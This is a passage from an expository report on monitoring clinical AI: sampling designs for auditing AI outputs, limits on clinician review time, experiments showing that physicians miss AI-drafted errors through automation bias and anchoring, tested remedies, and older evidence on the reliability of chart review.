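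A risk-triggered sample needs a random sample beside it. For example, an automated check flags 500 of a month's 10,000 renewals, and physicians read all 500 along with a random 475 of the 9,500 unflagged ones. They find 20 serious errors among the flagged cases and two among the others, assuming for simplicity that they notice every error. Dividing 22 errors by 975 cases gives an error rate of 2.3 percent, which is far too high because the physicians read all the high-risk cases but only one in 20 of the others. Each unflagged case they read represents 20, so the two errors stand for about 40. The estimated total is 60 errors, or 0.6 percent of all renewals.

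The check therefore caught only about a third of the errors. If the physicians had read only flagged cases, they would have found 20 errors and had no reason to suspect the other 40. The estimate is rough, since two errors in the random sample are compatible with a monthly total from about 25 to 165. Even so, the company would learn from it that its automated check needs work.

A company might instead test the automated check by measuring how often it agrees with clinicians. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, show how this measure can mislead. In one of their constructed examples, five of 100 notes are unsafe. The AI judge misses all five and wrongly flags five safe notes, yet it agrees with the clinicians on 90 percent of the notes. The researchers recommend reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases and separately analyzing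 any sample that a team chose for its high risk.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of sample to audit Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. Four of the six authors work for the company. They drew 20,000 real conversations at random and used an AI judge to look for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. Psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but the app's own safety classifier had missed. They found three conversations about self-harm in which the user never received crisis resources.

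Clinicians also read 600 of the 20,000 conversations, chosen at random, without seeing what the automated systems had concluded. They found no failures, which gives an upper bound of 0.5 percent on the failure rate. Based on this sample alone, there could have been as many as 100 failures in the 20,000 conversations. The sample had only about a 9 percent chance of including any of the three known failures, but it covered conversations that the judge might have missed, which the flagged sample could not.

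The 0.5 percent bound is also less reassuring than it sounds, because most users weren't at risk. Only six of the 600 conversations contained signs of suicide risk or self-harm. Ash gave crisis resources in all six, but with so few cases, the true failure rate for users at risk could be as high as 39 percent. To narrow that range, the company would need to search for and read many more conversations with people at risk. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that their random sample may miss rare but serious failures.

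*RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well AI systems use what people told them in earlier conversations, had a similar shortage. In a sample of 1,169 ordinary messages, only 40 required memory, so the researchers searched for more and found 364. They used the extra messages to compare systems, but calculated frequencies from the ordinary sample alone.

### When the count has to start again

The 3/n formula applies only when all n cases come from the same system. If the company replaces the underlying model after 1,250 clean cases, those cases no longer count toward n. After 50 clean cases with the new model, the upper bound is 6 percent, even if reviewers miss nothing.

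Smaller changes can matter too. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that a clinical AI system changes when its developer alters the instructions or tools, or when the templates of the records it reads change. Successful review can also lead to changes. After clinicians found that the Grow Therapy coach was agreeing too readily with clients about their conflicts with other people, the company reduced how much earlier conversation the coach could draw on. This probably improved the coach, but it made conversations from before the change weaker evidence of how the coach would behave.

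Starting from zero after every small change would be excessive, because most updates leave most behavior alone and a company can rerun a fixed set of old cases to see whether known failures have come back. Detecting a new kind of failure is harder. Suppose the service with 10,000 renewals a month updates its model every three months. Each version would make about 15 serious errors, and physicians reading 5 percent of cases with a sensitivity of 0.3 would notice none of them in 80 percent of the versions. The 40 months from the earlier calculation would span more than a dozen versions.

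New patients can have the same effect as a new model. The first people to try an AI renewal service may be younger, more comfortable with technology and on fewer medicines than those who come later. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists changes in patients, clinical practice and equipment among the reasons that medical AI gets worse after release. It cites a review that found a plan for monitoring after release in only 9 percent of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The paper is about models that predict diagnoses and risks, but a chatbot's patients can change just as easily. Moving to a new hospital raises the same problem. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) warns that hospitals can't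 simply copy one another's thresholds for deciding which AI outputs need a clinician, and that they should keep checking the outputs they accept without review.

### Errors that come in clusters

The formula also assumes errors are independent, but software tends to repeat its mistakes. If an AI fails to ask one patient about pregnancy, it will probably fail to ask others.

Suppose physicians read 250 renewals for only 50 patients, five drugs each. If an error usually affects all of a patient's drugs, the physicians have effectively checked 50 cases, and the upper bound on the error rate is 6 percent rather than 1.2 percent. Utah's quotas count patients, which avoids this mistake. Vets face the same problem when they test many animals on one farm. Infection often spreads within a farm, so 250 healthy cows from one herd are weak evidence about the herd next door.

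Errors can also cluster in one group of patients. An AI that gets every renewal wrong for 1 percent of its patients has an overall error rate of 1 percent, which is within the 1.2 percent bound after 250 clean cases. The bound is correct, but it limits only the overall rate, not the rate within a group. A random sample might include only two or three of these patients, and the physicians might miss those errors. If the company can guess which patients are at risk, it can sample them separately.

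Reviewers' mistakes cluster as well. A sensitivity of 0.3 could mean that physicians have a 30 percent chance of noticing each error, or that they always notice three kinds of error out of ten and never notice the other seven. In the second case, reading for 40 months wouldn't reveal those seven kinds. The company would need a different reviewer or another source of information, such as a laboratory record.

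### How much reading clinicians can do

The volume of conversations limits how much reviewers can read. Grow Therapy's clients had about 350,000 coaching conversations in ten months. At an assumed five minutes each, reading them all would take about 29,000 hours. A full-time reviewer working 1,800 hours a year would need about 16 years, so finishing in ten months would take about 19 reviewers.

Published review times vary widely. *Explainable multimodal AI and neuro-symbolic clinical decision support system* reports a median of two minutes to check and sign an AI-written document in a feasibility study with a single patient. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of just over seven minutes to read a simulated primary care record, with a range from under a minute and a half to 20 minutes. The two times give a plausible range for reviewing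 coaching conversations, though neither study used them.

| Minutes per conversation | Hours for 350,000 conversations | Full-time years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11,700 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 29,200 | 16 |
| 7 | 40,800 | 23 |

Medical interviews probably take longer to review, because the reviewer also has to decide on a diagnosis and a plan. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), the full study of the AMIE version that leaves medical advice to a physician, found that reviewing and editing the AI's work took about 60 percent as long as a complete text consultation. Better AI drafts don't always save time. Three physicians in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) rated AI drafts of 24 patient reports about as highly as their own work but reported no significant time savings, because they still had to verify everything.

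Sixteen years of reading looks more manageable if many people share it. Grow Therapy's network has more than 25,000 clinicians, and over half of them have at least one client who uses the coach. If those therapists read their own clients' conversations at five minutes each, they would spend an average of about 14 minutes a month. They also know their clients, so they might notice things that a stranger would miss. But they would need to find the time, and *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* cites estimates that clinicians in outpatient care already spend close to 80 minutes a day reading charts before appointments. Therapists whose clients use the coach heavily would also have far more to read than others.

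Full review seems less feasible for AI note writers. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, one vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million encounters a week. The clinicians who saw those patients are supposed to check the notes, but having a second person spend two minutes on each would require about 950 full-time reviewers.

Workload can also determine which conversations count as suspicious. In the first half of the Ash audit, psychologists reviewed any conversation that the AI judge had flagged in at least one of four runs and the safety classifier had missed. There were 276 of these in 10,000 conversations, more than the clinicians could keep up with, and most were false alarms. For the next 10,000, Stamatis and colleagues required flags in at least three runs, which left 68 to review. The change looks reasonable because none of the 318 conversations with only one or two flags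 in the first half had turned out to be a failure, though that result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.94 percent among such conversations. After the change, clinicians would read them only if they came up in a random sample.

### What sampling does well

Sampling works much better for common errors than for rare ones. If an AI leaves an important detail out of one summary in ten, a random sample of 500 will contain about 50 examples. If the readers are careful, the estimated rate will usually be within about 2.6 percentage points of the true one. Reviewing the sample takes about 42 hours at five minutes a case. A sample of 500 is nearly as precise for a service with 10 million conversations as for one with 10,000.

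Many of the errors in AI-written notes are common enough that a random sample of a few hundred notes can estimate how often they occur. Physicians at the University of California, Davis found omissions in 18 percent of 356 drafts, and a random sample of that size would estimate such a rate to within about four percentage points. A clinic could use a sample like this to choose between two products, or to decide whether a product is good enough to use.

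Even physicians who miss most instances of a common error will soon notice it. If the AI makes the error in 10 percent of cases and physicians notice it 30 percent of the time when it occurs, they have a 95 percent chance of noticing it at least once within about 100 cases, which take roughly eight hours to read. But they would underestimate how common the error is, because they would find it in only about 3 percent of cases.

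The company can correct for this if it knows s. It can measure s by adding records with known errors to the physicians' queue without telling them which ones. If they catch 30 of 100 planted errors, an observed error rate of 3 percent suggests a true rate of about 10 percent. The planted errors need to resemble the AI's real ones, which is difficult for omissions that nobody at the company has thought of.

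## Experiments on whether clinicians notice AI errors

Researchers measure reviewer sensitivity by giving clinicians AI output that contains known errors and counting how many of the errors they correct. The sensitivity of 0.3 used in the sampling calculations comes from one of these experiments, in which doctors reviewed AI replies to patients' messages.

### Errors in drafted replies

Biro and colleagues (2025), in npj Digital Medicine, recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician read 18 simulated messages from patients, each with an AI draft of the reply, and edited the drafts before "sending" them. Four drafts contained an error, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

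- One misspelled the name of a drug.
- One gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

A physician could find the wrong drug name or the old vaccine guidance by checking the draft. They had to recognise the blood clot or the ketoacidosis as an emergency from the patient's message, while reading a draft that didn't treat it as one.

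The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and that only one physician addressed all four. According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct each error adequately. Only five noticed the ketoacidosis, so the danger did not make that error easier to spot.

Between 35 and 45 percent of the physicians sent each faulty draft without edits. Another 20 to 40 percent edited the draft but sent it with the error still in it.

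Afterwards, 90 percent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 percent considered the drafts safe to use. Fourteen of the 18 drafts were fine, so this view of the typical draft is understandable. But a hospital that surveys its clinicians about an AI's safety won't learn about the errors they missed.

The sensitivity of about one-third is a rough estimate. Twenty physicians each had four errors to catch, for a total of 80 chances. If those chances were independent, the 95 percent interval is about 23 to 44 percent. Four different errors might have given a quite different result. The patients were also fictitious, whereas a family doctor might remember that a real child has diabetes. Every physician worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing the reply themselves.

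Clinicians have found more errors when finding them was the whole task. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, asked three clinicians to compare AI summaries with their sources and highlight important content that the summaries had left out. Without assistance, they found 50.4 percent of the omissions. GPT-5 had labelled the omissions, and two clinicians who labelled a sample of the documents disagreed with some of its labels, and nearly as often with each other. Some of the "missed" omissions may therefore be details that a doctor would leave out. For the summaries of hospital records, GPT-5 classified nearly half of all source sentences as omissions, and a clinician who spent 11 minutes on a review could hardly highlight them all.

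Radiologists did even better at proofreading other radiologists' reports. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, mixed 100 reports containing 120 real errors with 100 clean ones. Four radiologists found 76 to 82 percent of the errors and almost never flagged a clean report. Two readers with no medical training found 30 and 46 percent. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a similar experiment by Gertz and colleagues, who planted errors in radiology reports.

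| Experiment | Task | Errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Edit AI replies to patients | About 33% |
| Bedi and colleagues | Find what AI summaries left out | 50% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Proofread radiologists' reports | 76–82% |
| Gertz and colleagues | Proofread reports with planted errors | 80–89% |

The radiologists knew they were looking for errors, and half the reports in Zhou and colleagues' experiment contained one. The researchers had also excluded any error that a reader could confirm only by rechecking the scan. Physicians who review AI output usually have to make a clinical decision at the same time, and the evidence they need may be outside the text. Their sensitivity is therefore probably closer to the figures at the top of the table than to those at the bottom.

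### What editing shows

Outside the laboratory, clinicians often edit or ignore the messages AI drafts for patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that few clinicians in real-world pilots used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them before sending. At a large New York health system, 75 staff used AI drafts only 19.4 percent of the time, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025).

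The New York physicians had many reasons besides errors to reject a draft. They preferred shorter drafts, and NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* explains that staff could always start from scratch or reply in their usual way. A physician may discard several drafts for being wordy and still accept one with a dangerous error. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study made many edits but often left the error in place.

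In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth (2026) drew on 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians to estimate how much editing AI drafts would need. They had language models draft replies to a test set of messages, then used another model to match each draft, sentence by sentence, with a reply from a clinician. They measured recall, the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained, and precision, the share of the draft that the clinician could keep.

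The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra instructions, had a recall of 0.43 and a precision of 0.20. A clinician starting from its draft would have had to delete about four-fifths of it and add more than half of the reply they wanted. Seegmiller and colleagues combined the two measures and estimated that the draft would reduce editing by 26 percent. They estimated that one clinician's reply, used as a draft for another clinician, would reduce editing by only 24 percent, so much of the predicted editing reflects differences in style and judgement between competent clinicians.

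In the study, models without special adaptation rarely asked about symptoms or medicines, a weakness that matters for safety. They asked about symptoms in 2 percent of their replies and about medicines in 5 percent, compared with 36 and 30 percent for clinicians. Training and more detailed instructions narrowed the gap.

In the study described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), clinicians wrote their replies without an AI draft. In one example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's reply suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet, while a physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Dartmouth describes the physician as replacing the AI's suggestion, but the example only shows that a physician writing without an AI draft thought of pregnancy. The same physician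 might not have thought of it after reading a plausible answer about diet.

Clinicians catch some serious errors at work. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave written feedback on AI summaries of patients' charts. They reported omissions more often than invented information, and one summary had described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the chart had "moderate". This feedback includes only the errors the physicians noticed, so it can't be used to work out what share of the errors they caught.

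Edit counts will also become a worse measure of how carefully physicians read drafts as the drafts improve. Physicians who change every draft have to read each one closely enough to rewrite it. If most drafts need no changes, a physician who sends one unedited may have checked it carefully or barely read it.

### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

Other experiments test whether wrong AI advice changes a physician's own judgement. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

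Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those given flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. These averages include three cases in which both groups had correct advice. If the errors lowered scores only on the other three, they lowered them by about 28 points. The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice.

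Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on physicians who read the wrong advice may therefore be larger than the group average.

The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so part of the difference between the groups comes from the good advice helping. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below a no-advice baseline.

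The physicians in Pakistan were still misled by AI errors after training, and because the trial had no untrained group, it is unknown whether the training helped at all. Clinical experience seems to offer some protection. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents on written breast imaging cases and found much lower odds of automation bias in the more senior of two groups (odds ratio 0.09), but the sample was small.

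*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment that found a similar pattern. Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that a new AI had categorised 50 mammograms, but the researchers had chosen the categories themselves. They made the first ten correct to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 percent when the suggestion was correct to 19.8 percent when it was wrong, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

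### Why clinicians miss errors

Clinicians may miss errors because language models write fluently and readers may take good writing as a sign of good medicine. The idea is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study in its review that tested it directly. A suitable experiment would put the same error into a polished draft and a clumsy one and compare how often physicians corrected it.

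Anchoring is a different problem, in which a person who sees an answer before forming their own tends to adjust from it, often too little. A physician who reads "stomach bug" first may look for signs of one in the child's message, even if they don't particularly trust AI. There is some evidence of this in clinical text. Shan Chen and colleagues reported in The Lancet Digital Health in 2024 that the replies oncologists wrote with GPT-4's help resembled its drafts more than the replies they wrote alone. In the trial in Pakistan, physicians also moved towards wrong written advice, but this could reflect anchoring, trust or both.

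Attention can also decline over time. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines on long patrols. Volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Biro and colleagues suggested that a decline in vigilance might explain some of their physicians' misses, because most of the drafts were fine. However, their physicians reviewed only 18 messages, which is a short session compared with Mackworth's test or with the workload of a physician on their eightieth renewal of the day.

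People also miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when they aren't tired. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed about 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one.

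Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found the same effect in mammography in 2013. Radiologists missed 12 percent of cancers in a test where half the cases were cancers, and 30 percent when the researchers slipped the same cases into ordinary screening work.

The evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare comes from studies of images, and none of the text experiments above varied how common the errors were. If the same effect occurs with text, most of these experiments overestimate reviewers' sensitivity. Four of the 18 drafts in Biro and colleagues' experiment contained an error, whereas a physician reviewing a good renewal system might read hundreds of cases between serious errors.

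### Remedies that researchers have tested

Having clinicians form their own view before they see the AI's could reduce anchoring on the AI, but it can also anchor them to their own first answer. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this approach in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

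Before opening an AI-drafted reply, a physician could read the patient's message and note the main concern. The physician who thought of pregnancy in the Dartmouth example had effectively done this. This step would take time, and hospitals buy reply drafters to save time, so a clinic could require it only for messages that mention a new symptom.

Another approach is to direct the reader's attention to the passages most likely to be wrong. In Bedi and colleagues' system, an AI judge scores each source sentence on how important it is and how likely the summary is to have omitted it. The system flags sentences that exceed the thresholds for both scores. The researchers set these thresholds using documents with known omissions, so that the system should miss, on average, no more than 15 percent of a document's omissions.

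In one experiment, clinicians working alone highlighted 50.4 percent of omissions. When they were given flags, the clinicians and the flags together covered 79.0 percent, and the reviews took no longer. But the higher figure counts every flagged omission as covered, even if the clinician did nothing about it. The clinicians' own highlighting rose only to 60.3 percent, and that rise could be due to chance because the experiment had just three readers and 75 reviews. An automated check of the edited summaries found similar improvements with and without flags. The flags therefore showed clinicians more omissions but may not have led them to correct more.

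Flags also become less useful when errors are rare. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* tested AI proofreaders on 1,000 radiology reports, where they found only 12 to 14 errors. Only 6 percent of the simplest system's flags were correct. Adding an extra checking step raised this to 16 percent, but about five in six flags were still false alarms. Radiologists who see that many false alarms may well dismiss the correct flags too.

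A warning about the whole recommendation may be easier to use. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians with AI training to receive ChatGPT-5.1's advice either alone or with two warnings. One gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set expectations. The other was a traffic light with an accuracy score for each case, the average of ratings by three AI models from different developers. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

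This is good evidence that warnings can help, although the trial can't show which of the two was responsible. The researchers also inserted the errors deliberately, and other AI models may detect these more easily than the errors ChatGPT makes on its own. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light could be green when it should be red, and the physician might then check even less.

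Results on whether the AI's explanations help are mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percent more accurate than those with no AI, and 7.2 percent more accurate than those who saw only its answer. A list of possible diagnoses helped less. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can make people trust wrong advice more. Step-by-step reasoning probably helps most when the mistake is visible in one of the steps.

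A hospital could also have a second person read each record. Two physicians who each independently caught a third of the errors would together catch 1 − (2/3)², or 56 percent. Their reviews are unlikely to be fully independent, because both would read the same plausible draft, and the second may read less carefully knowing that a colleague has approved it. Second reading also takes staff time. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* describes double reading of radiology reports as slow and imperfect, and says that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals already review more than 100 reports a day.

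The second reader could be another AI. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, built one at Stanford to check drafted replies. Before judging a draft, it retrieves up to five similar past messages and clinicians' replies to them. On 100 test drafts, it found 58 percent of the specific errors that a physician had identified, compared with 29 percent without the past messages. Fewer than half of the errors it reported matched the physician's.

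If the AI's misses were independent of the reviewing physician's, the two together would catch about 72 percent of errors. The physician would still have to believe the correct warnings and not waste time on the false ones. The AI would also need to recognise emergencies like the child's ketoacidosis, and the Stanford test doesn't show how well it does that.

Planted errors can measure sensitivity and also test whether any of these remedies works in daily practice. Airports already use a similar method, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tells screeners whether they caught them. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe's mammography study shows that researchers can plant test cases in clinical work too, and that testing readers outside their ordinary work can overstate how well they perform.

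For prescription renewals, the planted cases could be fictitious patients, with software to stop any approved prescription from reaching a pharmacy. If a physician reads 500 cases a month and one in 50 is planted, the physician would see ten planted errors a month, or 100 in ten months. If the physician caught 30 of those 100, the 95 percent interval for the catch rate would be about 22 to 40 percent. Ten physicians would together see 100 planted errors in one month, but pooling their results would hide differences between them.

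The planted cases might also keep physicians more alert, because they would see errors more often. The company would then have to keep planting cases, since the measured sensitivity might not last if it stopped.

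## Evidence from chart review and supervision of human clinicians

Hospitals, insurers and licensing boards judged care by reading records long before AI. Usually a physician reads a colleague's chart and decides whether the care was good enough. Researchers have tested these judgements, and some of the problems they found would also affect anyone who reviews an AI's work.

### How often reviewers agree

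Suppose two doctors read the same 100 prescription renewals. Each rejects ten, but only four of the rejections are the same. They both accept 84 renewals, so they agree on 88 of the 100.

Much of that agreement could be luck. If each doctor rejected ten renewals at random, they would both accept about 81 and both reject about one, for 82 percent agreement. Kappa is a statistic that measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

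κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If the first doctor rejects a renewal, the chance that the second does too is only 40 percent. A high concordance rate, like the ones Utah uses to judge Doctronic, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many cases each reviewer rejected.

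Real reviewers often do about this well. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* cites a 1994 meta-analysis by Goldman that found an average kappa of 0.31 when physicians judged the quality of care, and a later review by Lilford and colleagues that found values from 0.32 to 0.70.

Reviewers agree much more when they only have to extract facts. In *Medical Marijuana Documentation Practices in Patient Electronic Health Records*, two people independently extracted 61 items from each of 30 charts and reached a kappa of 0.97. Reviewers of AI transcripts would probably agree more often on "Did the AI ask about pregnancy?" than on "Was this renewal safe?", but someone would first have to think of the right factual questions.

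A company could also average several reviewers' judgements. In *Profiling quality of care*, reviewers rated care on a six-point scale. Real differences between records accounted for 46 percent of the variation in ratings for high blood pressure and diabetes, but only 16 percent for acute problems. The rest came from noise and from some reviewers being harsher than others.

The reliability of an average of k reviews is V / (V + E/k), where V is the variance between records and E is the variance from reviewers and noise. To reach a reliability of 0.8, a hospital would need about five reviewers per record for high blood pressure and 21 for acute problems. Few hospitals could afford that for routine review. A hospital that only wanted to estimate an overall rate would also make better use of reviewers' time by having them read more records.

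Noisy judgements are a particular problem when the event is rare. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors in hospitals killed 44,000 to 98,000 Americans a year. Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer then asked physicians to review 111 deaths at seven hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the reviewers thought that optimal care might have prevented 22.7 percent of the deaths, and rated 6 percent as probably or definitely preventable.

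But the reviewers often disagreed about the same death, and the reliability of their ratings was only 0.34. After adjusting for this variation and for how ill the patients already were, Hayward and Hofer estimated that with optimal care, only 0.5 percent of the patients would have lived another three months in good cognitive health.

The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) published a critique suggesting that some reviewers may have wanted, perhaps unconsciously, to show that errors were less common than people claimed. The critique also noted that the reviewers' 6 percent was close to the 8 percent in an earlier large study. Reviewers can evidently produce similar averages while disagreeing about individual patients, although two groups of physicians might also share the same bias.

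The same problem could distort an AI's measured error rate. The service in the sampling calculations handles 10,000 renewals a month and makes five serious errors. If physicians read every case with a sensitivity of 0.3, they would miss three or four of those errors. If they also wrongly objected to 1 percent of the good renewals, they would raise about 100 false objections, and the company would greatly overestimate how often its AI erred.

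### How the outcome affects the judgement

Reviewers also judge the same care more harshly when they know it ended badly. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 anaesthesiologists summaries of 21 cases in which a patient was injured. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that changed only the outcome, making a temporary injury permanent or a permanent injury temporary.

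Changing the injury in a case from temporary to permanent reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. The real cases came from a study of malpractice claims that relied on independent reviewers, and APSF explains that the investigators wanted to know how much bias those reviewers introduced.

Physicians who review AI records could judge them too harshly or too leniently. If a patient ends up in hospital, reviewers might fault an interview that they would otherwise have accepted. Most patients in a random sample will have come to no obvious harm, so reviewers might excuse an AI that ignored a symptom.

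Sign-off before release avoids this bias because there is no outcome yet. In retrospective review, physicians can record their judgement of the transcript before finding out what happened to the patient.

### What charts leave out

To find out how accurate a chart is, researchers need to know what happened during the visit. One method uses standardised patients, who are actors trained to play a particular case. They visit a doctor unannounced and afterwards report what the doctor did.

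John Peabody and colleagues used this method in *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000). Actors presented eight cases, covering four common conditions, to each of 20 physicians at two VA clinics. The researchers scored each visit on how many of the recommended steps the physician had taken, then scored the chart from that visit and the physician's answers to a written version of the case.

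The physicians took 76.2 percent of the recommended steps according to the actors, but 65.6 percent according to the charts. The written cases came closer to the actors' reports, at 71.0 percent. Peabody's team repeated the comparison with 116 physicians at two VA hospitals and two private centres. Computerised cases were again significantly more accurate than medical records, according to UCSF (2004).

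Charts record conversation especially poorly. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour*, a systematic review, includes a comparison of charts with audio recordings. The charts included 83 percent of the blood pressure measurements doctors took, but only 31 percent of their advice to stop smoking and 29 percent of their advice about alcohol. A reviewer with only the charts would conclude that these doctors rarely gave such advice.

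An average score can also hide errors in opposite directions, because doctors leave out some things they did and record others they didn't do. *How accurate is the medical record* (Weiner, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared 105 notes by 36 VA physicians with audio that standardised patients had secretly recorded. The notes left out 455 findings and included 181 that never took place. Ninety percent of the notes had at least one error. The notes also supported billing 40 visits at a fairly high level, but the recordings supported only 23.

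For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (2019), Berdahl, Moran and colleagues sent observers with audio recorders to 180 emergency department visits. The nine doctors were in specialist training and believed the study was about how they spent their time. Three others withdrew their data after learning the study's real purpose.

The observers could confirm only 53.2 percent of the body systems that the doctors claimed to have examined. For questions about symptoms, they could confirm 38.5 percent of the body systems recorded. Many of the recorded systems came from a standard phrase stating that all other systems were normal, and excluding that phrase raises the figure to 54.2 percent. Berdahl and colleagues suspected that text filled in automatically by the record software was partly responsible.

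The unconfirmed examinations were mostly of body parts unrelated to the patient's problem. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, the observers couldn't confirm 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that area (5 percent), compared with 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose or throat (82 percent). The doctors seem to have done most of the relevant examinations but also recorded irrelevant ones they hadn't done.

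Clinicians' notes may also omit what patients bring up themselves. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compares recordings of 49 VA visits with the clinicians' notes, and most of the notes left something out. Healthcare Innovation's *Patient Concerns Often Missing From Medical Records* reports that clinicians documented psychosocial problems 92 percent of the time when they raised the problems themselves, but only 45 percent of the time when the patient did.

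### Errors that look like good care

Some mistakes don't show up in a chart because the doctor never learned the fact that would have exposed them. For example, a patient's diabetes may be getting worse because they can't afford their medicine. They hint at this, but the doctor misses the hint and prescribes a higher dose. Researchers call this a contextual error. *Implementation of a patient-collected audio recording audit & feedback quality improvement program* notes that a reviewer with only the medical record would think the doctor had acted correctly.

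To measure these errors, researchers sent standardised patients to 111 internists. The patients' stories contained clues to a medical complication and clues to something in the patient's life. The doctors followed up 63 percent of the medical clues and 51 percent of the clues about the patient's life. Their treatment plans were free of error in 73 percent of visits where neither clue led to a complication, but in only 22 percent of visits where the patient's circumstances complicated the treatment.

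*Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care* cites research on 400 such visits. In that research, doctors who overlooked these clues were more likely to order unnecessary tests and treatments, at a median extra cost of $231 per visit.

The VA has since used recordings of real visits to look for contextual errors. *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* describes a programme in which patients record their own appointments. Reviewers check whether the doctor asked about each clue and whether the treatment plan took the answer into account. The doctor then receives a four-line summary of each recorded visit.

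Reviewers could read AI transcripts in the same way, looking for anything the patient said that should have led to another question and checking whether the AI asked it. This would catch the ignored dizziness, but not the ibuprofen, which the patient never hinted at.

### Searching charts for signs of harm

Trigger tools provide the best evidence in favour of retrospective review. A trigger is an entry in a chart that suggests something may have gone wrong, such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a drug or the use of an antidote. Nurses or pharmacists search the chart for triggers and, if they find one, look more closely for an adverse event, meaning harm caused by medical care. A physician then confirms or rejects their finding.

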